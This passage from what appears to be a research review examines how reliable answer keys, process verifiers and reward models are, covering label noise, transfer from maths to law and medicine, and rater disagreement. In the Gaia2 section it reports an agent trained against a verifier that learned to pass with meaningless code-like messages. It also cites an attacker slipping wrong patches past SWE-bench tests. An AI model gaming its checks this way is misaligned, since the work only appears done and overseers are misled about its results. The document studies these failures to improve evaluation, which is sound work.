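Math-verify's 5.95% comes from a test set of items on which it and o3 disagreed, so it does not measure math-verify's accuracy in ordinary use. Aggarwal and colleagues started with 200 such items, 100 in each direction, and describe the set as adversarial for math-verify. Two people labelled every item, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both gave the same verdict. Because there are only two possible verdicts, exactly one checker is right on each item, and their scores must add up to 100%. Assuming both checkers are right whenever they agree, math-verify would be about 99% accurate if they agree on 99% of everyday answers, and about 53% accurate if they agree on half.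 The test set does not show how often they agree. It also leaves out every answer that both checkers misjudged in the same way, so 94% is not o3's general accuracy either.

The set is somewhat more informative about other verifiers, since their verdicts did not determine which items were included. Models trained to compare answers agreed with the labels on 82% to 92% of items, and general models only prompted to do so agreed on 92% to 95%. One trained verifier, with 3 billion parameters, rejected about a third of the equivalent answers. The comparison probably favours models that judge much as o3 does, because o3 was right on nearly all of these items.

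The same paper describes an answer key built without any human solutions. For a training set of 248,748 generated problems, Aggarwal and colleagues had an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, answer each problem eight times, and they used an answer as the reference if at least five attempts agreed on it. Voting filters out occasional errors, but mistakes that the model makes consistently end up in the key. Counting the votes also required a verifier to decide which answers matched, and its verdicts were sometimes inconsistent. It might match a first answer with a second and the second with a third, but not the first with the third.

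### The 20% figure for PRM800K

Step labels are harder to audit because there is usually no stored answer to compare them with. The best-known set is PRM800K, the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. Gupta and Joshi write that about 20% of its labels are wrong, citing *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which links to a comment on the dataset's GitHub page. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also puts the accuracy at around 80% and refers to a GitHub discussion. The estimate therefore comes from an online discussion rather than a published audit.

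It is also unclear whether the 20% refers to step labels or whole solutions. Gupta and Joshi apply it to labels, whereas Zeng and colleagues compare it with the share of whole solutions labelled correctly. PRM800K has about 11 labelled steps per solution. If 20% of the step labels were wrong and the errors were independent, about 91% of solutions would contain at least one wrong label. If instead 20% of solutions contained a wrong label, only about 2% of the step labels would be wrong. A process verifier would therefore train on about ten times as much label noise under the first reading as under the second.

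Lightman and colleagues monitored their labellers with quality-control problems, for which researchers had marked in advance the steps that could reasonably be called incorrect. They mixed 10 to 20 of these problems into each round and removed labellers whose work became too poor. This catches careless labellers, but a labeller who passes can still make mistakes on harder problems.

Zeng and colleagues audited their own step labels. They had used a language model to find the first bad step in solutions to college-level multiple-choice questions, and they read 90 of the solutions themselves. They agreed with the model on 83% of the solutions it had labelled fully correct and on 70% of those in which it had marked a mistake, for an estimated 75% overall. The model had been given the reference answer and definitions of good and bad steps. When the researchers removed both, agreement on the solutions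 labelled fully correct fell to 7%. They did not remove the answer and the definitions separately, so the contribution of each is unknown, but the drop suggests that automatic step labels could be much worse in subjects that have no answer key.

### Faulty keys on hard problems

Few people can check the answer to a very hard problem. FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems written and vetted by experts, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, with human review still to come. A corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338 problems in the full set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Some problems may have been faulty because of their wording, so 42% is not necessarily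 the share with wrong stored answers.

Answer keys can also contain errors after they have been checked. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many fields, and other researchers published a verified version of it. For *The Missing Primitive* (2026), experts reviewed 200 problems from that version and excluded 18 as unsuitable. The official answers to 15 (8%) of the remaining 182 were wrong. Correcting them changed 11 of the strongest model's results from incorrect to correct and none in the other direction.

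Errors in an answer key distort the results of strong models most, because a larger share of the answers marked "incorrect" are right. Suppose the key is wrong on 8% of questions, and a model is as accurate on those questions as on the rest. If the model is right 30% of the time, about 3% of its rejected answers are actually correct. If it is right 90% of the time, the share rises to about two fifths, because it makes few real mistakes.

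OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a curated set of 500 programming tasks scored by running tests on the submitted code. The audit covered the 138 tasks that o3, a strong model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious problems with the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

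In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many programs that worked. Other tests checked for behavior that the task description didn't mention. One task came from a code change that fixed three separate faults in a function, and its tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one. OpenAI notes that models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

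The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the rest. Selecting difficult tasks also made the audit more likely to catch tests that reject good programs, which make a task look hard, than tests that accept bad ones, which make it look solved. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on this second kind of error, in which an automated attacker got a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks.

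Stricter tests can be wrong too, because they sometimes reject correct programs. On MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests accept 15.3% of the programs that an extended set of tests rejects. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong.

### An agent that learned to pass an empty message

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, found an error in their own verifier only when they trained an agent against it. Gaia2 is a benchmark of tasks in a simulated smartphone, such as working out which city most of the user's friends live in. Its verifier checks every action by the agent that changes something against a reference list. Fixed rules check exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model judges free text, such as the wording of a message.

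Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as the reward for reinforcement learning. On search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message to the user, the agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complicated text that looked like code. The text contained no useful information, but the verifier's language model accepted it. The researchers then added a general check on message style, which stopped the behaviour in follow-up experiments.

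They also tested the verifier with a method close to Xin's. They took a reference list of actions, changed it in a way they knew would keep it valid or make it invalid, and checked whether the verifier's verdict was correct. They point out that such tests catch only behaviour someone has anticipated, and that the altered lists may not resemble what an agent would really do.

For this reason, they also labelled 450 real agent runs by hand. The verifier's verdict matched the label in 98% of the runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were successes. A simpler judge, which received all the actions and criteria in one prompt, matched the label in 72% of the runs, and only 53% of those it accepted were successes. The 450 runs came from agents built on various models, but a policy rewarded by the verifier may produce quite different runs, as the empty messages showed.

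### From an audited set to a trained verifier

Gupta and Joshi argue that audits of fixed answers may understate how often a policy produces exploitable errors during training, although nobody has measured this directly. They cite a reference-free verifier that accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak generator but 83% of those from a stronger one. An audit using only the weak generator would have missed the higher rate.

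Measuring how label errors affect a learned verifier requires a separate experiment. A researcher could train one verifier on the faulty labels and another on corrected labels, then compare them on answers known to be correct or incorrect.

All these audits also need a way to establish the right verdict, whether from a rewrite that preserves the answer's value, a corrected solution or agreement among a panel of engineers. There may be no right verdict on advice to restart a patient's blood thinner after a bleed. An auditor could still paraphrase the advice and check whether a verifier gives both versions the same score, but that would test only the verifier's consistency.

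## Tests of math-trained verifiers in other subjects

A maths verifier takes text as input, so a developer can run it unchanged on a legal or medical answer and still get a score between 0 and 1. Researchers have tested whether that score predicts correctness outside mathematics, mostly with exam questions, because an answer key makes right and wrong answers easy to count.

### Weighted voting in fourteen subjects

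The broadest test is the VersaPRM study of February 2025. Zeng and colleagues drew about 150 questions from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, and had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, write many solutions to each. They then compared majority voting, which picks the most common answer, with weighted voting, which adds up the verifier's scores for the solutions behind each answer and picks the one with the largest total.

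Suppose seven of 16 solutions choose option B, with an average score of 0.5, and six choose D, with an average score of 0.7. B wins the plain vote by 7 to 6, but D wins the score-weighted vote by 4.2 to 3.5. If a verifier gave every solution the same score, the two methods would always agree, so an uninformative verifier offers no improvement over plain voting.

The table shows accuracy in seven of the subjects with 16 solutions per question. The last three columns give the change in percentage points from weighted voting. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and LlamaPRM800K are process verifiers trained on PRM800K, the human step labels for maths solutions. VersaPRM is LlamaPRM800K after further training on all 14 subjects.

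| Subject | Plain vote | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 62.40% | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +2.94 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +2.00 | +1.80 | +7.46 |
| Biology | 75.38% | +0.31 | +1.00 | +4.62 |
| Law | 35.93% | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.20 | +0.67 | +1.47 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | +0.34 | +0.47 | +4.30 |

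Qwen2.5-Math-PRM added 4.80 points in maths but only 0.35 in law and 0.34 in philosophy. The law test had 145 questions, so 0.35 points is about half a question. Zeng and colleagues report a gain of 1.3 points in law for this verifier in their abstract, but in their tables that figure is for Math-Shepherd, another maths verifier. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's gains in physics and chemistry fall between those in maths and those in law and philosophy, which would make sense if the skill that carries over is mainly checking calculations.

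In best-of-N selection, where the verifier alone chooses the answer, none of the open maths verifiers beat a plain majority vote outside maths. A poor verifier lowers accuracy less in weighted voting, because the result still depends mostly on how many solutions support each option.

### Retraining on all fourteen subjects

A small gain in law cannot be explained by the solutions alone, because VersaPRM gained 7.93 points on the same questions, or eleven to twelve more correct answers. Weighted voting helps only when the right option appears among the solutions but loses the plain vote. If that had rarely happened in law, no verifier could have gained much.

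For the retraining, Zeng and colleagues used 84,098 solutions to 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions. A language model labelled the steps, and in their own audit the researchers judged its labels correct for about 75% of the solutions. The retraining still improved results in every subject, including maths, so labels with this much error can be useful when the alternative is no labels from the subject.

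Practice with the format of MMLU-Pro questions might explain some of the improvement, but not all of it. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained one version on only the maths part of the new data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The mixed version did better outside maths and slightly better in maths too. However, the training and test questions do come from the same collection.

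### A ranking that holds only in maths

VersaPRM is a discriminative process verifier, the usual choice because process verifiers had beaten outcome verifiers in maths. Lee and colleagues tested whether this preference is justified in other subjects. They trained discriminative and generative versions of both outcome and process verifiers, using the same underlying models and procedure for all four. Because they trained new verifiers on the 14 subjects, their experiment tests whether the best design for maths is also the best elsewhere, not whether a verifier trained on maths transfers to other subjects.

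In maths, the results mostly matched earlier work. The discriminative process verifier beat the discriminative outcome verifier, and both generative verifiers beat them, with the generative outcome verifier slightly ahead. Across the 14 subjects, the discriminative process verifier lost its advantage and the generative process verifier fell behind the other three. The generative outcome verifier did best overall, with solutions from five different models, and had no notable loss in any subject. It also led on science questions from GPQA. On exam questions in medicine and law, it beat the generative process verifier on solutions from one model and roughly tied with it on those from another. However, writing out ten checks per solution took about a hundred times as long as computing one discriminative score.

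The two settings differ in label quality as well as subject. The process verifiers learned from human step labels in maths, but in the other subjects they learned from step labels that a language model wrote for VersaPRM. The outcome verifiers' labels came from an answer key in both settings. Outside maths, the process verifiers therefore had worse labels while the outcome verifiers' labels were about as good as before, and this alone could change the ranking.

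Lee and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by randomly flipping some of the step labels in PRM800K. The discriminative process verifier got much worse. The generative process verifier held up well, even though in the abstract they blame label noise for its poor results outside maths. In the body of the paper, they offer another explanation. They kept a written check for training only if its verdicts matched the labels on every step up to the first error. Long solutions give more chances for a mismatch, so this filter removed many of them, and the verifier trained mostly on solutions shorter than those in the test. Across the 14 subjects, the verifier tended to gain less where the lengths differed more, with a correlation of −0.625. But better labels and a looser filter neither closed the gap in length nor improved the results, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

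### How errors add up over steps

Step-by-step scoring also becomes more likely to reject a correct solution as the number of steps grows, even if the labels are good. A process verifier usually scores a solution by its lowest step score, so the solution passes a cut-off only if every step does. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects each sound step 3% of the time, independently of the others. It then rejects about 14% of correct solutions with five steps and about 46% of those with 20 steps (1 − 0.97²⁰).

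Wrong solutions also pass less often as they get longer. If the verifier accepts each correct step 97% of the time and a false step 30% of the time, a solution with one false step passes 27% of the time when it has five steps and 17% when it has 20. Among solutions of equal length, length therefore doesn't change how likely an accepted one is to be right. It causes errors when solutions of different lengths are compared, as in voting and best-of-N. A correct solution with 60 steps would pass only 16% of the time, less often than the wrong one with five.

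Lee and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the expected squared error in the logarithm of a process verifier's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, provided that errors on different steps are not too strongly correlated. For outcome verifiers, they derive an upper limit that does not depend on length, although this relies on an assumption about how much the verifier's error varies. In their tests on the 14 subjects, process verifiers lost more accuracy than outcome verifiers as solutions got longer. The comparison between subjects is weaker evidence, because the correlation between solution length and gain was −0.608 for the generative process verifier but only −0.058 for the discriminative one.

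Using the lowest step score also penalizes solutions that make a mistake and then correct it. In ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions with human step labels, 15.3% contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Process verifiers did particularly badly on these, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones. Whether a verifier should reject such solutions depends on its purpose. Some recovered from a mistake, but others may have reached the right answer by luck. A developer who wants valid reasoning may be happy to reject those.

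### Direct measurement on clinical reasoning

Voting tests only indirectly whether a verifier can find mistakes. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly in medicine. For each of 6,500 questions, it pairs sound reasoning with a version in which language models inserted errors of up to 14 types. A team of 86 physicians reviewed the results. In one example, the altered reasoning includes a made-up blood test result but still reaches the right diagnosis, so a label based on the final answer would be "correct".

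They also guarded against a common problem in transfer tests, that a verifier may fail only because its input was formatted wrongly. Each maths verifier first had to come close to its published results on ProcessBench, and the three that didn't got no medical score. The table shows the three that did, along with a general model prompted as a judge and a verifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on separate clinical examples. J is calculated by treating each step as an answer to accept or reject.

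| Verifier | Wrong steps rejected | Sound steps accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 31.7% | 94.5% | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 4.7% | 99.7% | 0.04 |
| RLHFlow-Llama3.1-8B-PRM | 5.5% | 94.7% | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 as a judge | 79.0% | 74.3% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, clinical training | 75.7% | 95.2% | 0.71 |

The best maths verifier missed more than two thirds of the wrong clinical steps. The RLHFlow verifier rejected wrong steps and sound steps at almost the same rate, so its verdicts carried practically no information. The verifier trained on PRM800K rejected very few steps, but it rejected wrong steps about 16 times as often as sound ones. Its scores may contain useful information that the fixed cut-off of 0.5 throws away, and a developer with some labelled clinical examples could try a stricter cut-off before giving up on the verifier.

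Zheng and colleagues prompted 20 models to act as judges, five of them specialized in medicine, and GPT-5.4 had the best overall score. It caught slightly more wrong steps than the clinical verifier but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another 2026 model, caught only 41.5% of the wrong steps. General ability therefore helps a good deal, but it doesn't guarantee that a model prompted to check clinical reasoning will do it well.

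The clinical verifier caught 97.5% of the steps with an altered number, but 68.8% of those with a missing safety check and 53.4% of those that skipped a necessary earlier step. An omission adds no false statement, so detecting it requires knowledge of what should be there. Including examples of missing safety checks in the training set raised detection of these errors by 20 points, compared with an equally large set without them.

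Errors also need not add up as badly as in the calculation with 0.97. This verifier passed 98% of the sound solutions, which average about eight steps. If it had judged each step correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, only 77% would have passed.

But when Zheng and colleagues used the same verifier for weighted voting on medical exam questions, it added only 0.24 to 1.10 points, and just one of the six gains was statistically significant. Best-of-N did worse than plain voting in five of the six cases. A verifier can therefore detect inserted errors well but improve voting very little, perhaps because the mistakes models make on their own differ from inserted ones. So Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's 0.35-point gain in law does not alone prove that it cannot find legal errors. The low detection rates in medicine are stronger evidence of failed transfer, at least for inserted errors.

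### Evidence that some ability transfers

Zheng and colleagues also tested the reverse transfer, from medicine to maths. Before clinical training, Qwen3-8B scored 10.8 on ProcessBench, whose score combines finding the first error in faulty solutions with accepting sound ones. After training, it scored 55.3, close to the 56.5 scored by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which had trained on maths steps. The low starting score is partly due to the prompt, since another prompt gave 2.0. But a separate comparison that held the share of accepted sound steps nearly equal also showed a clear improvement in finding maths errors.

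Zheng and colleagues conclude that transfer is asymmetric, since maths verifiers miss most clinical errors while a clinical verifier does fairly well on maths. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the underlying models differ. Two of the three maths verifiers started from a model specialized in mathematics, whereas the clinical verifier started from Qwen3-8B, a general model that may already have been good at maths. When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the same clinical training, it did slightly better than the Qwen3-8B verifier in medicine but scored only 25.2 on ProcessBench, a maths benchmark. A fairer test would be to train Qwen3-8B on maths steps and then run it on the clinical examples.

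Hao, Li and colleagues (2025) offer more indirect evidence in *RL of Thoughts*. They trained a tiny "navigator" model to choose a language model's next move, such as reasoning one step further, splitting up the problem or revising the last step. The reward was Math-Shepherd's score for the result of each move. They trained separate navigators on maths problems, GPQA's science questions and StrategyQA's multi-step commonsense questions.

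The navigator trained on GPQA reached 53.6% on its test questions, compared with 45.5% for a majority vote over four solutions. The navigator trained on maths reached 51.3% on the same questions without any science training, so training on GPQA added ten correct answers out of 448. On StrategyQA, the navigator trained on that subject answered one more of the 687 questions correctly than the one trained on maths. Most of the benefit seems to come from a way of organizing the work that is useful in any subject, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether Math-Shepherd gives useful rewards in science or commonsense reasoning.

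### Training on coherence between steps

*ContextPRM* (2025) describes an attempt to train a verifier that transfers across subjects. The training is meant to teach the verifier to check whether each step follows from the one before, which matters in every subject, and to rely less on facts from a particular field. A language model first relabelled the VersaPRM training solutions, looking for misread questions, logical gaps and irrelevant steps as well as factual errors. The new verifier then learned to judge each step from only the question and the previous step.

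In the nine subjects furthest from maths, weighted voting with this verifier gained an average of 6.5 points over plain voting, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM. Zeng and colleagues report a gain of 3.31 for VersaPRM on the same subjects with 16 solutions, so the size of the lead depends somewhat on the set-up. In maths, the new verifier was 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM. Outside the maths-related subjects, the new labels alone added 0.84 points over VersaPRM and the new training method alone added 1.07, but together they added 4.3.

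It is less clear that the verifier learned to judge coherence. In one of the paper's examples of success, a solution names biotin as the vitamin needed to break down fatty acids by beta-oxidation, but the correct answer is riboflavin. VersaPRM gave that step 0.98 and the new verifier gave it 0.01. The step is coherent with the question, and recognizing the error requires some knowledge of biochemistry.

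The relabelling also shows how unsettled step labels are outside maths. The new labels put the first error earlier in 43% of all the solutions and marked an error in a quarter of those originally labelled fully correct. Some of this difference was intended, because the new instructions were stricter. But both sets of instructions were reasonable, and better voting results don't show which labels are right.

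### Knowledge, style and labels

A maths verifier could fail on a legal answer because the underlying model has too little legal knowledge, or because its verifier training covered only mathematical reasoning and it does not apply its legal knowledge to legal arguments. A verifier retrained on legal answers could also fail because some labels are wrong, or because they force a yes or no where correctness is a matter of degree. Most of the experiments change several of these factors at once.

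Some evidence suggests that math-trained verifiers may struggle in other subjects because they lack the relevant knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and LlamaPRM800K were trained on the same maths labels, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM started from a maths model and LlamaPRM800K from a general one. In subjects far from maths, LlamaPRM800K gained about twice as much, although both gains were below one point. Zeng and colleagues also found that a maths-specialized starting model benefited less from retraining on all 14 subjects, which they attribute to its limited general knowledge.

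Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because VersaPRM and LlamaPRM800K share the same underlying model. Retraining raised the gain in law from 0.97 to 7.93 points with at most 500 law questions, too few to teach the model much law. The retraining probably taught the verifier to use knowledge the model already had, though some facts may have carried over from the training questions to the test. The results in *ContextPRM* support this interpretation. Training on psychology alone improved weighted voting by an average of 3.6 points across subjects, and training on philosophy alone improved it by 3.4, so much of what these verifiers learned was not specific to a subject.

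A maths verifier never trained on legal labels, so errors in those labels cannot explain why it fails in law. Wrong labels can limit what retraining achieves, however. Zheng and colleagues provide the cleanest estimate of this effect, having trained their clinical verifier with and without the physicians' corrections, on the same questions and with the same procedure. Without the corrections, the share of wrong steps it caught was 6.6 percentage points lower, and the share of sound solutions with a false alarm rose from 2.1% to 5.6%. The corrections helped, but the difference they made is much smaller than the gap between the clinical verifier and the maths verifiers.

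None of these studies tests the effect of binary labels. The labelling instructions for VersaPRM distinguish good, acceptable and bad steps, but Zeng and colleagues merged the first two before training. A direct test would train two verifiers on the same answers, one with a single verdict for each answer and the other with the full range of expert opinion. It would be easier to separate the effects of missing knowledge from those of style. If adding the relevant statute or clinical guideline to the verifier's input sharply improved its verdicts, missing knowledge was probably a large part of the problem.

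### A new subject, but still an answer key

Almost all of these tests use questions with a stored answer. Lawyers might argue about a law question in MMLU-Pro, but exactly one of its options counts as correct. Moving from maths to law changes the facts and the style of argument, but not the assumption that each question has one correct answer. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the verifiers would judge legal advice on which good lawyers differ, or matters of taste such as creative writing.

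Weighted voting depends on this assumption because it needs groups of solutions that share an answer. Sixteen legal memos, unlike solutions to a multiple-choice question, would all be different, so the verifier would have to choose one without any votes. This is best-of-N selection, and the maths verifiers did no better at it than plain voting, even on questions with an answer key. VersaPRM's training labels also depended on the key, since the labelling model was given the correct option.

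MedPRMBench comes closer to real professional judgement because physicians reviewed each step. When Zheng and colleagues had other physicians independently label a sample of 1,000 cases, the two sets of labels differed on about 15% of the steps. To give each step a single verdict in the finished benchmark, the researchers adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models' votes favoured it, and they dropped 1,600 cases in which the correction failed this test. Some of those corrections were probably mistakes, but others may concern steps on which careful doctors disagree. Zheng and colleagues kept the original annotations and the models' votes, so other researchers could search these for contested items.

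## Studies of questions on which competent people disagree

Two doctors may disagree about the patient recovering from a bleed because of a careless reading, a real difference of judgement or an unclear question. The question may be unclear because the notes leave out her kidney function and each doctor assumes something different, or because the instructions ask whether the advice is "appropriate" without defining the word.

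Raters may disagree because of carelessness, an unclear question or a real difference of judgement. Only carelessness is noise in the ordinary sense. An unclear question has to be clarified, since adding raters would only show how people guess, while a real difference of judgement remains even after the question is clear. A researcher could separate the three causes by asking the same raters again some weeks later, then supplying the missing information and counting the remaining disagreements. Most datasets contain only one verdict per rater and item, so researchers have to infer the causes from indirect evidence.

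### Physicians grading medical answers

HealthBench is a large set of health conversations in which physicians judged whether a model's reply met a given criterion, for example on emergency referrals or on asking for missing context. Its creators reported agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and a model grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these verdicts, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They therefore agreed on 77.5%, which is above the published range, so the two figures must come from different calculations.

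Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians would agree by chance. The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of their verdicts. Two people answering "met" at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the physicians disagreed a little over a third less often than they would have by chance.

The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained by either. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually harsh or lenient graders do not explain the disagreement. They conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural. But each physician graded a case only once, so the data cannot distinguish a hurried slip from a considered judgement. The 81.8% includes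 both, and carelessness could still cause a good part of it.

The evidence about unclear questions is better. For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether the conversation left out needed context or was ambiguously phrased, and whether the medicine was uncertain. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, which would raise a rate of 15% to 31%. Uncertain medicine had almost no effect (a factor of 1.01). This is surprising, but the physicians were grading replies, not choosing treatments. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently may still agree that a reply should admit the uncertainty, and disagreement was lowest, at 19.2%, on criteria about hedging. Even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better questions would help, but most of the disagreement would remain.

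Doctors also disagree in their ordinary work. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' readings matched 75.3% of the time overall but only 48% for atypia, a borderline finding. In field trials of psychiatric diagnoses, agreement on major depression was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between physicians' verdicts in HealthBench was roughly 0.36 on the same kind of scale.

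### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice sent some of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2021, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), 50.6% of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. In 2014 the figure was 49.5%, from a much smaller sample. If the committees had chosen at random in 2021, the rate would have been about 78%, so the actual rate was 35% lower. The HealthBench physicians beat chance by almost the same margin, although a committee's decision draws on several people.

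Agreement over all papers looks more reassuring because committees reject most submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) gives a typical acceptance rate of 23.5%, at which two committees choosing at random would still agree on about 64% of decisions. A verifier that perfectly predicted one committee's decisions would therefore look accurate overall when tested against the other's, but would agree on only about half of the papers the other accepted.

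The experiments measure total disagreement but don't separate its causes. Some reviewers may have read too quickly, the conference may not have defined what merits acceptance, and researchers differ about which problems matter, but an "accepted" label doesn't record any of these factors.

### Forced choices and response sets

The physicians and committees each had to give one verdict, but a rater may think more than one is defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when researchers ignore this. It compares forced choice, where a rater picks a single option, with response sets, where a rater marks every option that could reasonably apply. For a yes-or-no question, the possible response sets are "yes", "no", and both.

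Their model links the two formats through the way people settle their own doubts. If the question is whether a comment is toxic, then

share choosing "toxic" = share who find only "toxic" reasonable + (share who find both reasonable × chance that such a rater picks "toxic").

Suppose two groups of 100 raters read the same comment, and raters who find both verdicts reasonable pick either one equally often.

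| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 30 | 10 |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 70 | 50 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 40 |
| Forced to choose, picks "toxic" | 30 | 30 |
| Forced to choose, picks "not toxic" | 70 | 70 |
| "Toxic" is in the response set | 30 | 50 |

Both groups' forced choices split 30 to 70. Suppose a cautious website removes any comment that at least 40% of raters could reasonably call toxic. It should keep the comment if its raters are like group A and remove it if they are like group B, but it cannot tell from the forced choices which group it has. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this information is recoverable only if the options cover every response set, for instance by including a "maybe" that raters must choose whenever both verdicts are reasonable.

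This affects the choice of judge. Suppose the raters are like group B. One candidate judge has the views of group A and, when forced to choose, answers "toxic" 30% of the time. It matches the human choices exactly but keeps a comment that the website should remove. A second judge has the views of group B but answers "toxic" whenever it finds both verdicts reasonable. It therefore answers "toxic" 50% of the time and appears to agree poorly with the raters, although its response sets lead to the right decision.

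To see how often such reversals happen, Guerdan and colleagues used 11 tasks that involved rating texts on properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. They chose the best judge according to each of many agreement measures, then checked how well it filtered out texts with some property and how well it estimated how common that property is. In the final version of the study, which used nine commercial models as judges, they report that judges chosen with conventional forced-choice measures performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. On some tasks, both methods led to the same judge.

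In an earlier version with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxicity under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. But when measured against response sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the human response sets are simulated. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who picked the negative option would also have found the positive one reasonable. They varied this probability over the range they measured in the judges, which was 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. The results therefore show how badly a selection can go if people resolve doubts in as many different ways as models do. When the assumed probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3, a measure that compared the full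 split of forced choices did nearly as well as response sets. Rating 100 items in both formats was enough to recover most of the benefit, so a developer need not collect response sets for every item.

### Creative writing with the errors removed

Two good pieces of creative writing may differ only in matters of taste. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench to test whether reward models can predict readers' preferences in such cases. A reward model here is similar to an outcome verifier, but it usually learns from people's choices between two responses instead of from an answer key.

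The researchers had 20 language models write stories, poems, speeches and other texts. An automatic filter then removed about 15% of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or failure to follow the instructions. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair of texts entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. A reward model is right on a pair if it gives the preferred text the higher score, so guessing yields 50% accuracy.

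| Reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four score-only models | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B (generative) | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (generative) | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (generative) | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The score-only models average 52.7% over both languages. One of them, the mathematics reward model AceMath-7B, scored 46.8% in English and 53.5% in Chinese. The exact average is doubtful because the published English results for AceMath-7B match those for a much larger model in seven of eight genres and overall, which suggests a copying error. Ying and colleagues describe the average as indistinguishable from chance, but RM-Mistral-7B reached 62.6% on the English pairs, far above what chance would explain.

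The abstract gives the accuracy of generative reward models as 81.8%, but that is the English result of the best of three such models. The three average about 65% across both languages. Writing out reasoning is not enough by itself for high accuracy, since the other two generative models did much worse. The 14 language models prompted as judges averaged 53.9%, and those built to reason at length did no better than the rest.

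The way the pairs were selected makes it hard to say whether the 81.8% reflects a taste that people share. If three annotators each prefer one of two texts, at least two of them must agree, so the first rule only removes pairs with too many ties. The required gap in scores probably removes most of the pairs that were close. A verifier could do well on the remaining pairs and still be useless on pairs that divide readers.

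Some of the pairs may also differ in cruder ways than taste. The typical rejected Chinese text scored 1, a mark for formulaic writing with significant problems. The preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so length might still have been a clue to which was preferred.

But every model judged the same pairs, so the filtering cannot explain why one reached 81.8% while others stayed near 50%. The labels must contain some pattern that a model can learn. Leftover defects do not explain the result very well either, because the best model did better in English, where the typical rejected text was competent but predictable. The pattern could be a taste common to most readers, or the standard the annotators learned in eight hours of training and practice on agreed examples. Asking untrained readers to judge the same pairs, along with those the filter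 removed, would help distinguish the two.

### A ceiling near 70% on everyday preferences

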